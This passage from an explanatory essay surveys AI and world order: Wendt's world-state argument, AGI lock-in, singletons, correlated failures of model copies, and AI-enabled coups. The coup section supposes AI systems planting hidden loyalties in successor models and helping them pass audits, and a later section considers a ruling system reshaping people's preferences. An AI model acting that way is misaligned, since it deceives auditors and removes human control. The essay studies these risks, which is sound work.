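| Society of states | States accept each other's right to exist, but still fight limited wars | Wars become costlier, and citizens don't want to die in them |
| World society | States settle disputes peacefully and recognise each other's citizens | Nobody has to help the victim if one state turns aggressive |
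| Collective security | All states defend any member that comes under attack | Any state can still leave, rearm and decide to kill foreigners |
| World state | A common authority enforces everyone's rights | Wendt expects it to last |

Progress towards a world state can also reverse for a while. Wendt argues that if Germany and its allies had conquered the world in the Second World War, either the conquered peoples would have broken away or their rulers would have had to recognise them, and that recognition would have created a world state.

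Great powers have the least to gain from giving up their independence. Wendt replies that small states will acquire more destructive weapons and may combine into new great powers, so staying independent will become more dangerous. In his later talk, he concedes that nobody can force the United States to join a world state. He expects Americans to join eventually because they will find it hypocritical to believe in universal rights while claiming a right to kill foreigners.

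Shannon (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, objects that Wendt neglects human choice while relying on it. If people's decisions move the world from each stage to the next, calling the result inevitable draws attention away from the conditions under which they would choose it.

The last step in the argument seems especially doubtful. France could legally leave its alliances and could in principle attack Belgium, but Belgians don't seem to feel unrecognised because of that. If states can live with such a remote danger for centuries, the process could stop at collective security. Wendt's favourite example, the European Union, partly supports this, since he says its members have given up a lot of authority but have been most reluctant to give up control of their armed forces.

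The theory is also hard to test, because Wendt counts movement in either direction as support. He takes mergers as evidence that power is being consolidated, and the many new states created by decolonisation as evidence that peoples are winning the recognition they need before they will join something larger. Wendt also cited the growing use of UN authorisation for military force, but Russia invaded Ukraine without it in 2022 and then claimed to annex four regions.

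Others doubt that a world state could govern well or keep the peace. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* describes worries that such a state would be strong enough to erase distinct cultures, or so remote that its laws meant little. In 1949, the theologian Reinhold Niebuhr argued that people obey laws mainly because the laws fit their community's idea of justice, so a community has to exist before a government can. Wendt partly agrees, since he thinks states must first develop a shared identity. Of the 278 wars that the political scientist Quincy Wright counted between 1480 and 1941, 28% were civil wars.

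AI could weaken some of the pressures that Wendt relies on. Citizens' fear of dying in wars would matter less to a state that fought with machines or with superorganisms whose members accepted deletion. It is also unclear whether AI systems would want recognition, although they might learn to want it from human writing.

### How AI could keep an institution stable

A world authority would need to outlast its founders, however it formed. Human institutions change because leaders die, successors reinterpret the rules and officials pursue their own interests. *AGI and lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that AGI would make much greater stability technologically feasible, because an institution could perfectly preserve a detailed account of its values and AI systems could competently pursue those values for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

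Preserving the text of the values is the easier part. Suppose an institution stores 11 copies of a file, compares them every year and corrects each bit to match the majority. If each copy has a one-in-a-million chance per year of getting a given bit wrong, an error survives only if at least six copies have it at once, which has a probability of about 5 × 10⁻³⁴ per bit per year. The chance of any lasting error in a trillion-bit file over a trillion years is less than one in a billion. This assumes that the copies fail independently, so it doesn't cover a guard who deliberately changes all 11.

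Constitutions drift partly because no text covers every future case, so judges have to interpret them. An institution could also save an emulation of a founder, have it rule on new questions, and reset it after each ruling so that its views never changed.

The harder part is building AI that reliably pursues the intended values, which nobody knows how to do. Showing that lasting stability is feasible also doesn't show that it is likely. Holden Karnofsky, who popularised the idea that this could be the most important century in history, identified lasting stability as a weak point in his own case and called his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*. Finnveden and colleagues' later paper is partly an attempt to make the argument more carefully.

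*What is lock-in?* gives Riedel's earlier definition, under which values are locked in if there is an AGI singleton whose values don't change. Only the singleton's values have to stay fixed, so the minds under it could keep changing theirs within the limits it enforced.

A singleton's stability also affects how likely one is to exist at any given time. Suppose a world of separate powers has a 1% chance per century of becoming a singleton, and a singleton has a 10% chance per century of breaking up. In the long run, the world would be a singleton for 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.10), or about 9%, of the time. If AI reduced the chance of a breakup to 0.01% per century, that share would rise to about 99%, even though singletons were no more likely to form.

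### What could keep such a world plural

Encryption would let opponents of a central authority plan in private. One kind, homomorphic encryption, lets a computer process data without being able to read it, so in principle a mind could run on a machine whose owner couldn't inspect or edit its thoughts. The technique is currently far too slow for anything like a large AI model, and the owner could still turn off the machine.

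Distance offers minds little protection within the solar system, where radio signals take only about four hours to reach Neptune. But the nearest star is 4.2 light years away, so a colony there would wait at least 8.4 years for an answer to any report. A colony that doubled in size every year would be more than 300 times as large by the time the answer came. Shulman therefore thinks emulations would need to form a singleton before they dispersed into space.

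Competition between jurisdictions can check bad governments. Bostrom notes that a badly run state may fall behind its rivals, lose people through emigration, or face a revolt by citizens who can see that life is better elsewhere. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* lists the loss of this competition and of the chance to emigrate among the main dangers of a world government. Digital minds could emigrate in seconds if another country offered them hardware, making it harder for any one ruler to keep them. But rulers can block emigration. East Germany built the Berlin Wall in 1961 after about three million people had left, and a hardware owner could refuse to release a mind's file. Competition can also reduce the number of jurisdictions if the fastest-growing one becomes strong enough to disarm the others.

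Governments are also unwilling to hand over power, especially over their armies. In 1954, the French parliament rejected a treaty for a common European army that France had proposed. Seventy years later, the European Union still didn't have one. Governments can block an institution that needs their consent, but someone who already owned all the hardware wouldn't need it. People who wanted to prevent that would have to object much earlier, perhaps when relying on a single supplier was simply the cheapest option.

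## What each combination means for war, lock-in and human control

The risks of war, of permanent rule by one group and of people losing control of AI depend on how AI systems are organised internally and on how many powers there are. A precaution that helps in one kind of world can be harmful in another. Rival powers, for example, can correct each other's mistakes, but they can also destroy each other.

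### War between unified powers

If several powers each run a unified system, the obvious danger is an arms race that ends in war. In Shulman's example, one side is made up of superorganisms and the other of ordinary individuals, and a surprise attack would destroy the enemy but the attacker would lose 90% of its inhabitants. The example shows that a power's internal structure can decide whether war looks worthwhile.

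Attacking gives each individual a 90% chance of death, so someone who cared only about surviving would support it only if the chance that the other side was about to strike was above 90%. A superorganism, by contrast, can replace its losses with new copies as soon as it has the hardware. Recovering from a 90% loss takes a tenfold increase, or about 3.3 doublings. If the economy doubles every three weeks, the attacker is back to its old size in about ten weeks and has no rival left.

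The threat of retaliation deters the individuals but hardly deters the superorganisms, even though there are two poles and both sides have the same weapons. Counting only poles and warheads would not predict this difference in caution.

The example probably makes attacking look too attractive. Retaliation would hit chip factories and power stations as well as inhabitants, and an economy without those might take years to start doubling again. A strike that completely destroyed the other side would also leave little to take except land and minerals. No attacker could be certain of success. If a successful strike doubled what a superorganism had and a failed one left it with nothing, it would need better than even odds to gain on average.

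An AI system that follows a human government's aims would have to weigh the deaths of that government's citizens, even if its own copies were easy to replace. The danger of war is greater if the system follows its own aims or serves a few people in a deep shelter. A rival could try to threaten something the system values, such as the resources its goal requires, but would first have to find out what the system values.

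In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill suggests that star systems may be far easier to defend than to conquer. That would prevent wars of conquest, but whoever held the most territory when settlement ended could keep it indefinitely. A multipolar world could therefore lock in an unfair distribution of territory without becoming a singleton.

### Copies that fail together

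War could also start by mistake. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. If copies of one model both raised such alarms and checked them, the check would add much less, because they could make the same mistake. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) calls this kind of shared failure "monoculture collapse".

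Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured how little extra copies can add. Ten agents running the same small Llama model traded on which of two answers to a question was correct. The correlation between two agents' errors, written ρ, was 0.70, where 0 means that their errors are unrelated and 1 means that they always err together. N such agents are worth about

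N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. Ten are worth 1.4, and no number of copies can be worth more than 1/0.7, or 1.43. The market of ten was right 67.6% of the time, no better than one agent working alone, at 70.2%.

The same correlation would badly weaken a safety check. If two checkers each miss 1% of false alarms, both will miss the same false alarm about 70 times in 10,000 when their errors have a correlation of 0.70, compared with once in 10,000 when their errors are independent.

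Using different models helps somewhat. Agents from different model families had a correlation of 0.40, which makes ten of them worth about 2.2 independent forecasters. But those were small models, and stronger ones may be more alike. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations between 0.74 and 0.82, though the models may have seen some of the answers in training. In a study of AI traders, *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that two highly capable models from different companies were more likely to err together than two weaker models from the same company. Rival powers could therefore misread the same event in the same way, even if neither had copied the other's weights.

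Some of this correlation seems fixable. Begin and colleagues traced much of it to a late stage of training that steers a model towards the answers people prefer. In one model, that stage raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80. Giving ten copies different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, lowered it from 0.60 to 0.44. They tested only two-choice questions about common misconceptions, so warning systems might behave quite differently. Even so, a human officer is probably a better second check than another copy, because people tend to make different mistakes from the model's.

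### One leader's AI workforce inside a state

Unity can also concentrate power within one pole without changing the number of poles. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) warns that a head of state who replaced soldiers, officials and workers with AI systems loyal to one person would no longer need anyone's cooperation.

This could happen openly. In a war scare, an army might rush to buy robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, without deciding which takes priority. If the head of state then gives an illegal order, the robots may carry it out.

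It could also happen in secret. The head of an AI company who had replaced the staff with obedient AI could order it to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models. Each generation would pass the loyalty on to the next, including the models the army eventually bought. Testing them at the time of purchase might be too late, because the company's existing AI systems could work hard to help the new ones pass.

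A plotter might be able to stage a coup without robots. Many officers could come to rely on the same AI adviser because it was the best available. Whoever controlled it could have every copy tell every officer, at the same moment, that the coup already had the army's support, which would be much harder to do with human advisers. Such a message could matter because coups often succeed when they seem certain to.

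A coup plotter wouldn't need the whole army either. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, some with only a few battalions. A coup in one of two superpowers would still leave two superpowers. But a coup in a country far ahead of all others could give its leader control of the rest of the world, so a unified system could also lead to a singleton this way.

Competition between AI companies lowers the risk of a coup but doesn't remove it, since an executive or official could still misuse one company's systems. Forethought's coup report recommends that no single person be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup, and that outside auditors check models, training data and code for hidden loyalties. It also recommends that armies buy from several independent developers. Buying from several developers should protect better against hidden loyalties than against shared mistakes,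 because a loyalty planted at one company wouldn't normally appear in another's models. It protects less well if one company's AI designs most of an army's equipment, since a hacker might then get into most of it through the same few flaws.

### One system in charge of the world

If one unified system rules the world, the outcome depends on its values. Beren Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, argues that its makers would have only one chance to align it, that is, to give it the goals they intend. He thinks researchers in 2015 would almost certainly have failed to align GPT-4 without seeing it or its predecessors. Developers instead spent years on trial and error with earlier models and found methods that work fairly well. If many AIs share power, a better second or third one can replace a flawed first one.

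A unified singleton with good values could be a very good outcome, because no competitor could force it to give them up. But if its values are bad, nobody outside can correct them. MacAskill imagines Stalin copying himself in the 1950s and filling the party leadership, the police and the army with the copies. He writes that such a regime could last indefinitely without outside interference. He also thinks world dictators would be more likely than average to be sadistic or psychopathic.

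A ruler could secure permanent power in stages. MacAskill describes a government that is fairly secure for 10 years, uses them to secure the next 20, and then uses those to secure the next 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If the risk of losing power were 10% in the first period and halved in each later one, the chance of never losing it would be about 81%. If the risk stayed at 10% per period, the government would eventually fall.

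Even apparent popular support would prove little, because a ruler who could design new citizens could make them approve of the regime. The ruler would then hardly need to watch them. Millidge argues that people's preferences are "fake" in an important sense if the ruling system can rearrange them. He suggests training AI not to overwrite minds except under specific conditions, while allowing limits on individuals who attack others or the constitution, as liberal states do. This rule would protect people only if the system followed it, so developers would need to test that while somebody could still stop the system.

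### One authority over many minds

A world republic of independent people is also a singleton, but its citizens can still argue, vote and organise. Bostrom thinks the main benefit of a good singleton would be to solve problems that separate powers may be unable to solve. His examples include arms races, a wasteful race to settle space, extreme inequality, and evolution towards forms of life that few people would value.

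The space race shows how large the waste could be. Suppose ten equal colonisers compete for a star system worth 100, and each one's chance of getting it equals its share of total spending. In the standard economic model of such a contest, each spends 9. Together they spend 90 on a system worth 100, so each gains 1 on average. If an authority assigned the system by lottery instead, they would spend nothing on the contest and each would gain 10 on average.

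Bostrom worries that a single state or small group might gain a decisive lead and take most of the world's resources, which a singleton set up beforehand could have shared more fairly. He also suggests that a singleton could change which traits succeed in evolution. Among Shulman's emulations, for example, competition could force everyone to adopt a software change that made them more productive but sometimes drove them insane. A world authority could ban the change because it would have no rivals to fall behind.

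The first disadvantage on Bostrom's list is that the singleton could turn out badly, and "all the eggs are in one basket". A badly run state can learn from better-run neighbours or import their technology. When China's leaders began to reform its planned economy in 1978, for instance, they could see how much richer Japan and Singapore had become. In extreme cases, other states can invade a badly run one. A world government would have no neighbours to correct it in these ways. It might also add costly layers of bureaucracy, and trying to create it by force could start the war it was meant to prevent.

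Variety within a singleton is probably its citizens' best protection. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately maintain different societies in different regions. People could then compare them and move between them, though nobody could escape the central government's reach. That government would also be a more valuable target for a coup than the government of one country among many, because whoever seized a world republic's AI-run army would face no foreign power.

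### Many minds and many powers

A world with many independent minds and no common authority is the most diverse of the four, but it also makes it hardest to pay for things that everybody wants a little. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) gives an example with $100 trillion and 10 billion people. Each person wants to meet basic needs, then spend on private projects such as simulations of themselves. Everyone also cares slightly about one shared good, such as new civilisations full of happy people, but values a dollar spent on private projects 5 billion times as much as a dollar spent on the shared good.

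| Who controls the money | Basic needs | Private projects | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | $400 | Nearly $100 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people, each acting alone | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people who coordinate | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

Coordination makes such a difference because a person who joins a deal gives up one dollar of private spending and gets 10 billion dollars of the shared good, which is worth twice as much to them. By the essay's formula for satisfaction, each person scores 260 if everybody acts alone and 505 if everybody contributes. But a person who kept their money while everyone else contributed would score 755, so everyone is tempted not to contribute.

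Voluntary contracts may not get shared goods funded. A contract that takes effect only if everybody signs fails when one person refuses. If it needs only 90% of people, each person can hope to be among the 10% who don't sign or pay. People might even edit their own preferences to stop caring about the shared good, so that nobody would ask them to pay for it. The essay therefore recommends spreading power widely among people without creating millions of independent governments. One government, or a fairly small number, would still be able to tax people for goods they vote for.

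This conclusion depends on what people want. If they always gave the same fraction of their income to shared causes, neither coordination nor how power is distributed would matter. With some other preferences, a dictator would give more to shared causes than a coordinated population would, because one person's private wants are easier to satisfy than those of billions. People might also agree to fund something bad, such as excessive punishment of wrongdoers.

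Competition can also erode values. Millidge notes that AIs that spend part of their resources on helping people may expand more slowly than those that spend everything on expansion. If each kind begins with half of all resources, and the helpful ones grow 9% a year while the others grow 10%, the helpful ones will have about 1% of the total after 500 years.

But competition can also favour cooperation. In a talk, Millidge argued that kindness, friendship and anger at cheats evolved because groups that cooperate beat individuals who don't. For AIs to develop something similar, they would need roughly equal power, repeated dealings, reputations and ways to punish cheats. Very large differences in power would undermine this, since the strongest AIs could ignore the rest. The ability to calculate exactly when cheating is worthwhile would also undermine it, because AIs with that ability would not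 need a general rule against cheating. A world of many minds therefore seems safest if somebody keeps power roughly equal and polices cheats, which is hard to do across many independent powers.

### What each side in the debate wants

In *Two AI futures to choose from*, the technologist Ramez Naam contrasts a single superintelligence, built by whichever trustworthy group gets there first, with a "Plural" world in which almost everyone has powerful AI. He argues that plural societies have done more for people's freedom and well-being, and that some of the last century's worst catastrophes came from concentrated power. He thinks the fear of runaway AI rests largely on thought experiments.

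The singleton he rejects is the unified kind. The plural societies he praises have many independent people, but each has a government that can arrest a citizen who is building a bomb. His history is therefore good evidence for keeping minds separate, but much weaker evidence against putting them under a common authority.

A commenter on Naam's post replied that diversity could also mean a "wonderful diversity" of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. If 1,000 independent groups each had a 1-in-1,000 chance of releasing an engineered virus in a given year, the chance of at least one release that year would be 63%. Millidge argues that well-behaved AIs could contain a few dangerous ones, much as societies contain criminals, provided that attack isn't much easier than defence. Nobody knows whether that condition will hold for biological attacks or cyberattacks.

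Others who expect many systems are thinking mainly about how AI is organised internally. Jang, in *Moltbook and the pluralist turn in AGI governance*, describes a Google DeepMind paper that expects general intelligence to emerge from a network of cheap, specialised agents. Its researchers think people could govern such a network more easily than a single model, because they could log and audit what the agents send each other. They also warn that the network might become dangerously capable before anyone noticed. This view doesn't settle how many powers there would be, since one company could own the whole network. A large number of agents also doesn't guarantee variety. Over a million agents registered within days on Moltbook, a social network for AIs, but Jang notes that they were overwhelmingly copies of one Claude model.

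Bostrom's case for a singleton applies only to a good one, which could be a democratic republic with great internal variety. Forethought prefers a quite similar world, in which power is spread among billions of voters under one or a few governments that can tax them. The two sound like opposites only because "singleton" often suggests one mind.

The dominance doctrine that Amadori and colleagues describe is much further from both. The leading state would promise not to interfere in other countries' affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence if they accepted an end to their own AI programmes, but nobody could hold it to that promise afterwards.

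Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wants the United States to win the race so that no dictatorship can use superintelligence to rule permanently. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) makes two further objections to his version. China might start a preventive war before the United States succeeded. If the United States did succeed, its monopoly could empower a dictator at home, who would have no rival abroad.
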